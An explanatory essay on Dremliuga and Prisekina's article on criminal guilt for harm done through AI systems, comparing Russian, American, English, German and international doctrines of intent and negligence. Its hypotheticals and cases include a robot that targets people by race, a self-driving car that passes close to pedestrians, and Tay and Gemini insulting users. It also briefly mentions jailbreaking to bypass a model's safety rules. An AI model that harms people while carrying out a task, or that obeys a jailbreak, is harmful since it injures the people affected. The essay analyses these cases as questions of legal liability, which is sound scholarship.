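# Roman Dremliuga and Natalia Prisekina on criminal guilt and AI systems

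## The article and the law of criminal guilt

*The Concept of Culpability in Criminal Law and AI Systems* is a 2020 article by two Russian legal scholars, Roman Dremliuga and Natalia Prisekina, in the *Journal of Politics and Law* (volume 13, number 3). It examines how a court should establish culpability when the tool of a crime is an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Culpability is the blameworthy state of mind that most crimes require. Russian lawyers call it guilt, and lawyers in common-law countries such as England and the United States call it *mens rea*. Dremliuga and Prisekina conclude that the existing law of guilt does not fit these crimes.

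Dremliuga and Prisekina are mainly concerned with the guilt of people. For intentional crimes, they want courts and legislators to reconsider how they determine culpability because, they argue, an AI system has, "in some sense", a designed cognition and will of its own. For negligent crimes, they focus on the developer, the person or company that designs, programs or trains the system, as someone who can anticipate and influence the harm. Their position here is milder than their general conclusion might suggest, and falls short of moving all liability from the user to the developer. They argue that freeing developers from all criminal liability would have very bad social consequences, but so would obliging them to take every potential harm into account, and that the law should find a balance.

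Dremliuga and Prisekina both work at Far Eastern Federal University (FEFU) in Vladivostok. Dremliuga has a degree in applied mathematics and wrote his doctoral thesis on internet crime law. He was deputy director for development at the law school when FEFU (2017) announced his part in an international project on AI. Prisekina's profile at the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) lists her as a professor of international public and private law and a vice dean at the school. She also runs the Vladivostok office of the law firm Pepeliaev Group and has a background in maritime, transport and employment law.

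An earlier version of the argument came out of the project, which the Association of Pacific Rim Universities, a consortium of 50 universities, launched in 2017 with money from Google. Contributors submitted twelve working papers and revised them after comments from one another. The resulting book, *AI for Everyone* (2020), edited by Kokuryo, Maracke and Walsh, reproduces drafts from September 2018. Dremliuga's chapter covers crime and criminal law in general, but one section has almost the same title as the article, and its conclusion on intentional crimes reappears nearly word for word in the article's abstract.

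The abstract contains the question, the positions on intent and on developers, and the overall verdict. The comparison of legal systems, the analysis of guilt into elements and the hypothetical cases come from the chapter, which Dremliuga signed alone, so Prisekina may not agree with every step. He wrote it for readers outside the law, apologises to academic lawyers, who expect longer work, and admits that his treatment of culpability leaves more questions than answers.

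### The act and the mind

Criminal lawyers divide a crime into an outward part, the *actus reus*, and an inward part, the *mens rea*. The *actus reus* is the conduct, together with any result the offence requires, such as a death. A failure to act can also count if the person had a duty to act. A prosecutor normally has to prove both parts and the connection between them. For example, someone who plans to kill a neighbour, and a week later runs the neighbour over by accident, has not committed murder.

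Dremliuga finds much the same pairing in countries with codified law, among them Germany, China and Russia. Russian textbooks divide a crime into four parts: the interest that the law protects, the outward act, the offender, and the offender's mental attitude. Guilt belongs to the last. In keeping with this division, Elena Antonova, another Vladivostok lawyer, considers whether AI is the "subject" of a crime, meaning the offender, or an instrument of it. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, she concludes that AI is for now only an instrument, and that the offenders are the natural persons who design, produce or use it.

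Dremliuga mentions one exception to the need for a guilty mind. In strict liability crimes, the prosecutor does not have to prove one, at least for some part of the offence. Common-law countries use strict liability mostly for regulatory matters such as food safety. Article 5 of Russia's Criminal Code rules out criminal liability for harm without guilt, so a Russian prosecutor who cannot find a guilty state of mind behind an AI system's harm cannot rely on strict liability instead.

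### Knowing and wanting

Guilt comes in degrees. Dremliuga borrows a common account in which the degree depends on a cognitive element, what the person knew or foresaw, and a volitional element, what the person wanted or was willing to accept. Russian law shows this scheme most clearly because the Criminal Code includes both elements in its definitions.

Article 24 recognises two forms of guilt, intent and carelessness (*neostorozhnost*). Under Article 25, intent is direct when a person understands that the act is socially dangerous, foresees that harmful consequences may or inevitably will follow, and wants them. It is indirect when the person foresees that such consequences may follow and does not want them, but consciously allows them or is indifferent to them. Article 26 divides carelessness into *legkomyslie* (literally "light-mindedness") and negligence (*nebrezhnost*). *Legkomyslie*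 means foreseeing that harm may follow but overconfidently counting on preventing it, without sufficient reason. Negligence means failing to foresee harm that the person could and should have foreseen with proper attention.

Article 27 covers mixed cases, such as an intentional beating that causes a death the attacker did not intend. The attacker is liable for the death only if careless about it, and the crime as a whole counts as intentional. Article 28 covers harm without guilt. A person has committed no crime if they did not foresee the consequences and, in the circumstances, either had no duty to foresee them or was unable to. The same applies to someone who foresaw the consequences but could not prevent them because extreme conditions or nervous overload exceeded what their mind and body could manage.

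Dremliuga's summary for foreign readers is looser than this. He lists four forms of guilt in the Russian Code: "intent, indirect intent, extreme recklessness and negligence". The Code does have four kinds of guilt, though not four forms, but "extreme recklessness" is a misleading name for light-mindedness. To an American lawyer, it suggests killing with extreme indifference to human life, which can be murder. A light-minded person, by contrast, expects the harm not to happen, and that expectation keeps the case out of intent. A Russian lawyer would classify the indifferent killing as indirect intent, which the Code's most important distinction separates from light-mindedness.

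Negligence is hard to fit into a scheme built on knowing and wanting, since the negligent person neither foresaw the harm nor wanted it. *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law*, a Russian article on whether digital technology calls for remaking criminal law, argues that the words "should have and could have" turn negligence into an evaluation that goes beyond psychology. The court compares what was in the defendant's mind with what ought to have been there. "Could have" also protects the defendant, because the court must consider that particular person's abilities as well as the general duty.

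The American scheme in Dremliuga's comparison is the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, completed in 1962 and from which many states have borrowed. It has four modes of culpability. For a crime defined by its result, they are:

- purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object;
- knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain;
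- recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it;
- negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk and is not, and the failure is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take.

The three forms of fault in English law are intention, recklessness and negligence. Intention can be direct, where the person aims at the result, or indirect ("oblique"). Since the House of Lords decided *R v Woollin* in 1998, a jury in a murder case may find oblique intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. Recklessness means unreasonably taking a risk one is aware of. Negligence is seldom enough for a serious crime, the main exception being manslaughter by gross negligence.

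"Indirect intent" therefore means different things in Russian and English law. If a person sees a one-in-five chance that somebody will die and does not care, Russian law treats this as indirect intent, and if somebody does die, it is murder. English law treats it as recklessness, because a one-in-five chance is far from virtual certainty. Dremliuga and Prisekina use the English doctrine of virtual certainty to explain how courts infer intent, and treat other countries' doctrines as similar. This obscures a difference that matters a good deal for AI, because harm from an unpredictable system is often foreseeable as a possibility but rarely certain in advance.

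### One death, five states of mind

A car hits a pedestrian on a crossing, and the pedestrian dies. The outward facts are nearly the same in each case below, and the driver's criminal guilt depends mostly on the driver's state of mind.

| The driver | Russia | Model Penal Code | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| steers at the pedestrian in order to kill | direct intent: murder | purpose: murder | direct intention: murder |
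| is fleeing the police, sees that someone on the crossing may die, and does not care | indirect intent: murder | recklessness: murder if the indifference to life was extreme, otherwise manslaughter | recklessness: manslaughter, or causing death by dangerous driving |
| sees the pedestrian, keeps up an illegal speed, and is sure of being able to swerve in time | light-mindedness: fatal traffic offence | usually recklessness: manslaughter | causing death by dangerous driving |
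| is reading a message and never notices the crossing | negligence: fatal traffic offence | negligence: negligent homicide | causing death by careless driving, or by dangerous driving in a bad case |
| is driving lawfully and attentively when the pedestrian runs out from behind a van | harm without guilt: no crime | no crime | no crime |

In Russia the step from the second row to the third is the steep one. Murder without aggravating circumstances carries six to fifteen years in prison, while a sober driver who breaks the traffic rules and carelessly kills one person faces at most five. Yet both drivers foresaw that somebody might die. The whole difference lies in the volitional element: one driver accepted the death and the other trusted, foolishly, in avoiding it. An American prosecutor could call both of them reckless. (The confident driver has an argument for mere negligence, if the confidence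 was so complete that no sense of risk remained.)

The English driving offences, by contrast, depend on how far the driving fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and the prosecutor does not have to show what the driver foresaw. So at least one legal system, faced with a dangerous machine in everyday use, has already made guilt for a serious crime depend less on the offender's actual state of mind.

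### A tool that learns

In all five of the table's examples, the car went where the driver steered it. A court can therefore infer the driver's state of mind from the car's path. It can do the same with a pistol because, as Dremliuga observes, practically every adult knows what follows from aiming at someone and pulling the trigger. He writes that an AI system is different from a "high-tech gun", though it may look like one, because some AI systems act with a high degree of autonomy and the behaviour of those that learn can be hard to predict. This makes the relation between the offender's act and the resulting harm more complicated than with other technology. In his view, this affects the mental side of the crime as well as the physical side.

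Dremliuga explained the technical basis more fully a year after the article, in a paper on police use of AI titled *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Gather and Analyse Evidence*. In it, Dremliuga and Korobeev (2021) complain that legal writers keep misunderstanding how engineers make these systems. Some Russian scholars still assume that a person writes out the steps a robot will follow, even when the robot runs on a neural network. In fact, engineers train most current systems on large amounts of data or through interaction with a source of data. The developer designs the architecture and then checks whether the trained system meets its goals, but does not specify every possible behaviour. Their example is Google's Go program, which surpassed human champions by playing 29 million practice games against itself, without anyone teaching it the winning moves. They infer that a developer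 can predict a system's behaviour only with a certain probability, and that even a specialist who understands its general characteristics will never foresee its output in each particular case.

The inference is sound, but it matters less in criminal law than it may seem to. Courts do not generally require a defendant to have predicted the particular case. The fleeing driver did not know which pedestrian would die, or whether any would. Someone who knows that a system goes wrong once in a thousand uses has foreseen the possibility of harm, and the remaining question under the Russian definitions is that person's attitude to it. According to a Council of Europe discussion paper, however, a person may escape guilt if the risk was totally unforeseeable by the generally acknowledged state of the art. Its example is a useful chatbot that produces false and possibly defamatory information once in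 10,000 uses, but this is better described as a risk worth taking than as one nobody could foresee.

Learning does change how closely a person's state of mind matches the event. Suppose the car on the crossing drives itself, and learned in training to pass close in front of pedestrians when it is running late. Its passenger, who wanted to catch a train, asked it to hurry to the station and may have given no thought to pedestrians. The developer knew that a car of this kind would sooner or later hit somebody, and had tried to make that rare. Neither of them chose the manoeuvre that killed the pedestrian, or knew that the car was about to make it.

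## Intent when the tool makes its own decisions

Cases like this one, in which a machine kills in a way that no person chose, lead Dremliuga to conclude that courts can no longer find intent in the usual way. His argument, in the chapter he wrote for Kokuryo and colleagues, comes down to five steps:

1. A person commits an intentional crime only by foreseeing the harmful result and willing it, in the sense of wanting or accepting it.
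2. A court cannot observe foresight or will, so it infers both from what the person did. With a gun this is easy.
3. An AI system that learns decides for itself how to carry out a command, and its decisions depend partly on the environment in which it operates.
4. The person who gave the command may therefore have neither foreseen nor willed what the system did.
5. So a court cannot infer intent from the person's act.

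Step 5 goes further than step 4 allows. If a system may do something its user did not foresee, a court cannot always infer intent from the command, but it may still be able to in most cases. The conclusion also mixes two problems. If the user wanted the death, the intent exists and the prosecutor's only difficulty is proving it. If the user did not foresee the death, there is no intent, and a court that acquits the user of murder has applied the traditional concept correctly.

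Step 2 has a weakness too. Dremliuga writes that if the gunman denies having foreseen or wanted the death, an English court would turn to virtual certainty, which he describes, too loosely, as covering probable consequences that are obvious to any sane person. But a jury needs no special doctrine to convict someone who aimed at a victim and fired, because it can simply disbelieve the denial. Virtual certainty is for people who had some other aim. The usual textbook example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to claim the insurance on its cargo. He does not want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will, and a jury may find that he intended their deaths. Dremliuga cites the doctrine for the easy case of the gun, but it deals with side effects, which are just what he finds difficult about AI.

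### What "own cognition and will" means

Dremliuga ends his discussion of culpability by calling AI a "gun" with "its own cognition and will". Later in the chapter he weakens this claim slightly, first saying that AI has cognition and will "in some sense", the wording the article kept, and then that it has "some analog" of them.

Dremliuga takes his definition of an autonomous machine from Brożek and Jakubiec's *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines* (2017), and they took it from the computing literature of the 1990s. Such a machine reacts promptly to changes in its environment, controls its own actions without another agent directing them, pursues goals, and runs continuously. A robot vacuum cleaner arguably meets this definition, which describes behaviour and does not require a mind. Brożek and Jakubiec deliberately chose a definition that is easy to meet so that their conclusions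 would apply to every autonomous machine, but those conclusions do not help Dremliuga. They argue that the law takes its ideas of intention and will from the everyday psychology with which people explain one another's behaviour, and that this psychology does not, at least today, allow machines to be treated as legal agents.

The argument depends only on the tool being unpredictable, not on it having a mind. A mind in the tool does not remove the user's intent, since a person who pays a hired killer is still guilty of murder. And a person who lights a grass fire may be unable to say where it will spread, so even a mindless tool can surprise its user. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already described the problem without assuming a machine mind in 2004, when he coined the term "responsibility gap" for harm that an AI system causes and for which no human meets the conditions of blame. According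 to Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, Matthias saw the lack of predictability and control as the main obstacle.

Talk of cognition and will also makes one of Dremliuga's inferences look stronger than it is. He notes that legal systems divide guilt into cognitive and volitional elements, and argues that because AI has cognition and will, its characteristics affect how guilty its user is. But the elements of guilt concern what the defendant knew and wanted. The machine's abilities matter only as facts that the defendant may or may not have known, like the range of a rifle or the temper of a dog.

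### When the user wants the harm

Giannini and Kwik, who study criminal law at universities in Italy and the Netherlands, regard deliberate crime as the easy part of the subject. Their examples include someone who programs a car to ram members of an ethnic group on the pavement, and a driver who switches on an automated car in unsuitable conditions to cause a crash. They argue that the system's sophistication hardly matters, because the person has used it as a tool. Prosecutors may have trouble proving intent, but modern AI does not create "an inherent responsibility gap" in such cases.

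In *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on German law, Kızılırmak (2025) reaches the same view and offers two comparisons relevant to step 3. Someone who sets out to kill with a defective drug need not understand how the drug works. Someone who orders a dog to attack is responsible for the attack, although the dog decides how to carry it out. The person must know and want the consequences in general terms. German law takes a similar approach to causation. It is normally enough that the result was foreseeable in general, unless it came about in a way far outside ordinary experience. By that standard, it is foreseeable that a self-driving car will misread its surroundings and hit someone, but not, or at least not yet, that its software will hack into a computer system.

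Kızılırmak attaches the condition that somebody can work out afterwards why the crime occurred. This may be hard with an opaque system. If a man's delivery drone crashes into a neighbour he hates, a prosecutor has to show that the man arranged the crash. But AI systems can also make proof easier, because a typed command, unlike a pulled trigger, records what the user wanted in the user's own words.

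A person can form intent after the machine has made its decision. In one of Kızılırmak's examples, a partly automated car is about to hit a pedestrian. The driver has time to brake but recognises the pedestrian as an old enemy and does nothing. Kızılırmak treats this as intentional homicide by omission, because the driver created the danger and therefore had a duty to avert it. Some scholars would exempt passengers of a fully automated car from this duty. Kızılırmak disagrees where a passenger has some means of intervening, but accepts that a rider in a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals cannot be responsible for failing to steer or brake.

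In the braking case, the car alone chose its path, yet the driver is still guilty of an intentional killing. A machine's freedom to choose its own means therefore does not generally prevent a finding of intent. Intent is harder to establish when the user did not aim at the result, as in all three of Dremliuga's cases.

### The side effect

In the simplest case, a person gives a command to an advanced system that understands speech, learns and controls its own conduct. The system kills somebody as a side effect of carrying out the command. Dremliuga finds it reasonable to suggest that the person is probably not liable, because they did not foresee the death, pull a trigger or choose a target. But he warns that this view could free the commanders of military robots from "any forms of criminal liability".

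It could do so only if intent were the only form of guilt. The commander may still have acted with indirect intent, recklessness or negligence, depending on what they foresaw or should have foreseen. Dremliuga avoids these possibilities by stipulating that the person "could not foresee" the death. On that assumption the person is innocent because the death was unforeseeable, not because the machine was autonomous. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning is innocent for the same reason.

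### The biased robot

In Dremliuga's most serious case, genocide, a commander orders a robot to eliminate all enemy combatants, but the robot has learned human prejudices in training and disproportionately targets those of one race. He writes that the effects would amount to a serious crime, but nobody would be liable because genocide requires intent and cannot be committed through negligence. His evidence that machines learn prejudice includes a 2017 study of word associations in ordinary text, not targeting systems.

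Dremliuga is right about genocide itself. Article 6 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. A commander who only wants to defeat an army does not have that intent. But Dremliuga calls genocide the most severe war crime, while the Statute lists it separately from war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the same killings may fall under one of those two headings.

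Whether the killings are crimes depends largely on who the victims are. Killing enemy soldiers who are still fighting is generally lawful in war, so if the robot killed nobody else, there may be no crime. If it also shot soldiers who had surrendered, or mistook civilians for combatants because of their race, the killings could be war crimes. They could be murder as a crime against humanity if they were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

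These crimes also require a guilty mind. Under Article 30, unless another rule applies, the person must mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In *Lubanga* (2014), the Court's Appeals Chamber interpreted that phrase as requiring virtual certainty. A commander who sends the robot out once, unaware of its bias, does not meet the test, but one who learns that it has been shooting civilians in every village and sends it into the next one unchanged probably does. Dremliuga therefore overstates his case when he writes that international criminal law "has no mechanism of liability" for committing such crimes with AI.

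He could have made a better case with Article 28, which makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures against them. If human soldiers picked their victims by race in order to destroy the group, they would be guilty of genocide, and a commander who carelessly failed to notice could be held responsible. A robot has no guilty mind, so on the ordinary reading it commits no crime for which its commander could answer. An army that replaces its soldiers with robots therefore removes a kind of liability that requires only negligence.

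The philosopher Robert Sparrow described a related dilemma in 2007, in what Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the classic statement of the problem. Sparrow argued that if we hold officers responsible for the autonomous weapons they order into use, we must accept that we will sometimes blame them for "actions over which they had no control". This seems too pessimistic to me-- 

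an officer does control the decision to send the weapon out, and a court can ask what the officer knew, or should have known, when making it.

### Tay

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from what people wrote to it on Twitter in March 2016. Users taught it pro-Nazi and insulting phrases, which it repeated in public. Dremliuga doubts that Microsoft set out to build a machine that insults people, or that a user who asked Tay a question expected an insult in reply, and he concludes that "nobody is culpable". His conclusion leaves out the users who taught Tay these phrases. Anyone who fed Tay a slogan to get it repeated foresaw and wanted the result, which is direct intent.

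There may also have been no crime to intend. The US Constitution protects most hateful speech. Insult is a crime in Germany and Turkey, but Kızılırmak describes it as one that requires intent, so a careless developer would not be guilty of it.

A developer's legal position can change once the abuse starts. Kızılırmak imagines Google's chatbot Gemini insulting its users. Google would then have a duty to stop it. If the company knew that the insults would continue and deliberately let them, liability for an intentional crime might follow, although a court would still have to decide which people in the company were responsible. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. Kızılırmak also remarks that such behaviour by a chatbot was not part of general life experience before Tay. Now that it is, a developer who released a similar bot would find it much harder to claim not to have foreseen its behaviour.

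### A robot clears a building

An operator orders a robot to clear the rubble from an old office building, knowing that a surveyor is lying on the second floor to inspect a pipe. People on the site normally work near the robot because its maker designed it to stop when it detects a person. This time it does not stop, and the surveyor dies. The operator only wanted the rubble cleared. How guilty the operator is depends on what they knew about the robot's earlier failures.

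If the robot had passed its tests and had never failed in this way, the operator had no reason to expect the death and is not guilty of a crime in Russia, the United States or England.

Now suppose the maker had sent a warning that the robot sometimes misses people who are lying down, and the operator never opened it. In Russia this is negligence, since the operator should and could have foreseen the death. Under the Model Penal Code it is negligent homicide, if ignoring the maker's messages was a gross departure from reasonable care. English law is more lenient. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine a boy's eyes properly and missed the condition that killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction for manslaughter by gross negligence, because the risk of death has to be obvious from what the defendant actually knew, not from what a proper check would have revealed.

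If the operator did read the warning, guilt depends on their attitude to the danger. Suppose the robot had missed one person in several hundred, and the maker then sent an update that the operator trusted without testing. The operator foresaw the danger but counted on the update to prevent it. A Russian court would call this light-mindedness, or find no guilt if the trust was reasonable. An American court would find recklessness if the operator was still aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

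If the tool fails one time in five and there is no update, the operator has little to count on except luck. A Russian court could well conclude that the operator consciously allowed the death or was indifferent to it. That is indirect intent, which makes the crime murder, as it was for the driver fleeing the police. American and English courts would again treat it as recklessness.

The failure rate does not strictly settle the question under Russian law, because an operator might know it and still sincerely believe that all would go well, but it does make that belief less plausible. Giannini and Kwik report that some scholars in continental Europe would distinguish intent from negligence by knowledge alone, based on whether the person knew of a grave risk or only a minor one.

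Finally, suppose the operator knew that the robot had never detected a person who was lying down. The surveyor's death was then virtually certain. An English jury may find that the operator intended it, and under the Model Penal Code the operator killed knowingly, either of which is murder. Russian lawyers usually treat foresight of an inevitable death as direct intent, even if the killer would have preferred another outcome. Only purpose, the highest degree of guilt in the American scheme, requires that the operator wanted the surveyor dead, which no record of the robot's failures can establish.

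A court can still infer the operator's state of mind from the order if it also knows what the operator had read. In a shooting, the act itself is usually enough, but with a learning system the prosecutor also needs the warnings, test results and incident reports, which may not exist for a new system.

Dremliuga's complaint has most force when the same order is given in a war, with a civilian in the surveyor's place. The operator would meet the test in Article 30 of the Rome Statute if the robot always fails, but not if it fails one time in five, because the death would then be a serious risk but far from certain. In Russia the operator in the second case could be guilty of murder, while the International Criminal Court would probably have to acquit.

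## When a developer is criminally negligent

On the building site, the operator's guilt depended on what the robot's maker had discovered and passed on. Dremliuga and Prisekina single out the developer for this kind of influence and foresight in *The Concept of Culpability in Criminal Law and AI Systems*. The developer chooses the training data, runs the tests and decides when to release the product, all before an operator gives any order.

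Dremliuga presumes that a developer who did not set out to commit a crime would be guilty of negligence, if anything. But many developers know how often their system fails, because measuring this is part of their job. A developer who knows the risk and releases the product anyway may be reckless or, in Russia, light-minded. The hardest question, how much risk a developer may take, is the same for recklessness as for negligence.

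### Too little liability and too much

In his chapter for Kokuryo and colleagues, Dremliuga rejects two simple rules. One would free developers from all criminal liability. Victims could still sue, but a developer whose revenue exceeded the compensation would keep selling the dangerous product. For example, a company that earns $50 million from a robot and pays $1 million to each of ten injured people still keeps $40 million.

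This argument leaves out other pressures, such as a regulator's power to order a recall. It also depends on the person who profits being the one who risks prison. In a large company, the shareholders take the profit, while the defendant may be a salaried engineer.

The opposite rule would make developers liable whenever they failed to consider a potential harm. Dremliuga expects fewer people would then work on AI "legally", because they could not predict their legal risks.

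Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) describe much the same choice as a "negligence dilemma" in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, which they wrote for the Council of Europe as independent experts. People who deploy an AI system can foresee that it may malfunction, but not how. One could conclude either that nobody is to blame or that those who deployed the system must answer for everything, which would amount to strict liability.

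Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez reject the first conclusion by comparing the deployer to a zoo director who lets out a tiger. The director cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable, since that is why they must be handled with care. The two authors also reject strict liability as disproportionate because society benefits from AI. The comparison shows that unpredictability is no excuse, but it doesn't show how much care is enough, because there are good reasons to let a self-driving car onto the street and none to let a tiger out.

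Courts have long taken positions between these extremes. Kızılırmak cites an 1897 German case in which a driver lost control of his horses and a blacksmith broke his leg. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held that the injury was foreseeable but that negligence also required a failure to take proper care.

### The missing standard of care

Suppose the maker of the building-site robot had trained and tested it only on people who were standing or walking. To prove negligence under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor must show that there was a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the robot failing to detect someone lying down, and that the maker should have been aware of it. This may be fairly easy, since people on building sites kneel and fall, and pictures of them are cheap to obtain. The prosecutor must also show that the maker's failure to notice the risk was a gross departure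 from the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. The failure looks gross if every competitor tests its robots on people in all positions, but if this is the first robot of its kind, there is no common practice to compare it with.

Dremliuga thinks the test is hard to apply at this point because AI develops too fast for it to make sense to set standards of care. He asks whether this means that nobody would be liable or that developers would be liable for everything, but neither follows. Kızılırmak explains that in areas without specific rules, German courts compare the defendant with a prudent and conscientious person in the same situation and social role. A court can make that comparison for a new kind of robot with the help of expert witnesses. But it is harder to call a departure from normal care "gross" when nobody has settled what normal care is, so the lack of a standard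 mostly helps the defendant.

Legislators can also write a standard that changes as the field advances. Germany's laws on nuclear power and genetic engineering require precautions that match the current "state of science and technology", without listing them. This wording is vague, which is a serious drawback in criminal law. Kızılırmak considers limiting criminal liability to duties that the law explicitly defines, but describes this as a far-reaching step.

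Some scholars instead use a formula from a 1947 American civil case. In its original form, a person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If $20,000 worth of extra pictures would have removed a 1% chance of a death valued at $10 million, P × L is $100,000, so the maker should have bought the pictures.

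In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper on crimes that AI agents organise, Krook (2026) treats B as the expected benefit of the AI system. He objects that developers could then excuse minor harms by pointing to a cure for cancer. The original formula is less open to this objection because it weighs the harm against the cost of the precaution. A robot maker can buy the pictures and still deliver all of the robot's benefits. But a developer who fails this civil test has not necessarily departed *grossly* from reasonable care.

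### Following the standard

Dremliuga and Prisekina write that manufacturers in other industries mainly defend themselves by arguing that they followed industry standards or other special rules. For a self-driving car, these include the rules of the road. The paper imagines a child jumping out in front of such a car, which can avoid the child only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If compliance decides guilt, Dremliuga and Prisekina argue, the manufacturer is negligent when the car breaks the rule to avoid the child, but escapes liability when the car stays in its lane and kills the child.

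The law does not generally require that perverse result. Breaking a traffic rule is not in itself criminal negligence. If the oncoming lane is empty and nobody is hurt, there is no injury or death to blame on the manufacturer. If the car scrapes another vehicle and bruises its driver, the manufacturer can argue that a reasonable person would have designed the car to do the same. The defence of necessity may also apply, since it covers causing a smaller harm when there is no other way to prevent a greater one.

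Obeying the rule does not guarantee an acquittal either. Kızılırmak gives the example of a driver who may have to move to the left, despite the rule against it, because children are playing on the right side of the road. A driver doing 80 km/h where the limit is 90 must also slow down for a pedestrian in danger. Germany's traffic regulations impose a general duty not to harm others alongside the specific rules. A manufacturer that programmed its cars never to cross the line, even to save a child when the other lane was clear, could therefore be negligent.

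The case becomes difficult if a motorcyclist is coming the other way. The necessity defence is then much weaker, because swerving would exchange one life for another. Courts would also have to settle whether the defence covers a developer, who decides months earlier what thousands of cars will do rather than reacting to an immediate danger as a driver does.

Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez suggest that states might limit criminal liability to people who depart from state-of-the-art standards or fail to take reasonable measures to control the risks. Krook draws on *Bolam*, an English civil case about medical treatment, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. The practice must also withstand logical scrutiny, so a careless practice is not excused just because the whole industry follows it. Krook sees accepted practices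 emerging in AI, including outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Kızılırmak gives standards less weight, treating compliance as an indicator of due care but not proof of it. Standards become outdated, and the companies that help write them have their own economic interests. Breaking a standard does not prove negligence either, because a developer may have taken an equally good precaution, or the standard may concern a different danger from the one that caused the harm. This is the better view for criminal law, at least while the standards are new, but it leaves honest developers less certain of their legal position, which is the problem Dremliuga wanted to avoid.

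### Warning the customer

The other defence Dremliuga examines is warning consumers. He writes that a developer who notifies consumers of a foreseeable risk "would not be liable", and cites the United Kingdom's General Product Safety Regulations 2005. These require producers to give consumers the information they need to assess and guard against risks that are not obvious.

He overstates the defence, because under the same regulations a warning does not exempt a producer from the other safety requirements. A warning also does little to protect people who never see it, such as the surveyor on the second floor.

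His practical worry is a good one, though. A toy maker can print a warning about small parts on the box, but the maker of a robot pet that keeps learning from the child who owns it does not know what the robot will be like in a year. The warning "This product may behave unexpectedly" is true but does not tell a parent what to watch for. The maker could send new warnings as reports come in, or test what the robot has learned before letting the robot act on it. If neither is possible, the maker may be negligent in selling a robot pet that keeps learning.

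### When somebody corrupts the learning

Dremliuga also asks how a programmer and a third party would share liability if the third party deliberately interfered with a system's learning, as Tay's users did. The saboteur can be guilty of an intentional crime and the programmer of a negligent one, because criminal guilt depends on each person's own state of mind and does not have to be divided between them. Pang and Olkhovik (2022), in *Criminal Liability for Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether Tay's creators were negligent for not building in a way to stop the abuse, but leave the question open.

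The programmer may reply that the saboteur's act broke the chain of causation. Krook discusses this defence for jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. He would allow it only against sophisticated attacks, so that developers could not rely on it after building weak safeguards. He would also require the developer to prove who the user was and that the user had jailbroken the model. This is too strict for a criminal trial, because the prosecution normally has to prove causation and a developer can raise a reasonable doubt without naming the attacker.

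### Negligence failures

Giannini and Kwik use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which no one can be legally blamed under the usual elements of negligence (risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness). They identify four main causes.

Limited knowledge can make negligence hard to prove. Driving with faulty brakes is obviously dangerous, but the owner of an automated car may not know that a reflection off a rooftop can cause it to make an error. Even the designers may be unable to explain a neural network's decisions. People who know less about their system can also more easily deny having foreseen the harm, so the law may reward ignorance. Negligence limits this incentive because it covers what a person should have known, but it does not cover dangers that no reasonable person could have known about.

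Another cause is lack of control. Giannini and Kwik doubt that human supervision solves the problem, because people who passively watch a machine lose concentration and may have only seconds to react. This mainly makes it harder to hold drivers and operators liable. Developers have control earlier, when they can still test the system or cancel its release, which supports Dremliuga and Prisekina's choice of defendant.

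Several people's small failings can also combine to cause harm, which is known as the problem of "many hands". Giannini and Kwik imagine a crash caused by mischievous data labellers, a programmer's oversight, lazy quality control, a faulty sensor and a board in a hurry for profit. The problem arose well before modern AI. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave overdoses to six patients, three of whom died. Kızılırmak attributes the accidents to software errors, poor design, inadequate testing and insufficient investigation, and says no single person was to blame.

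The remaining cause is generic risk. A defendant might have foreseen that "this family might get killed", that "I might hit a pedestrian", or only that "something might go wrong". Giannini and Kwik argue that people who make or use AI often foresee only this generic risk, which may be too vague for a conviction.

The chatbot in Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez's paper, which makes one error in 10,000 uses, illustrates the difficulty. In a million uses, the expected number of errors is 100. If the errors are independent, the total will usually be between 80 and 120, and the chance of no errors is practically zero. The developer can foresee the total quite accurately, but not which users will receive false information or whom it will be about.

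Because some errors are practically certain, the developer even seems to meet the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge. So does every large car manufacturer, since each knows that some people will die in its cars. Manufacturers are not murderers, because society accepts the risk of driving if they take proper care. The question about the chatbot is therefore whether a million uses justify 100 errors.

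### Permissible risk

German lawyers answer this question with the doctrine of permissible risk. Some useful activities remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Kızılırmak's historical example is the steam engine, which governments licensed and regulated instead of banning. A developer who has reduced the risk to a level that society accepts in return for the benefits is not negligent if harm still occurs. There may then be nobody to punish. On this view, some responsibility gaps result from a deliberate choice to allow a risky activity, and do not show that the law has failed.

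Kızılırmak argues that a person with this permission must still prevent harm that becomes foreseeable in a particular situation, if they are able to. A developer may be entitled to accept 100 scattered errors. But if complaints show that the chatbot keeps accusing the same schoolteacher of theft, the developer knows who is at risk and has to act.

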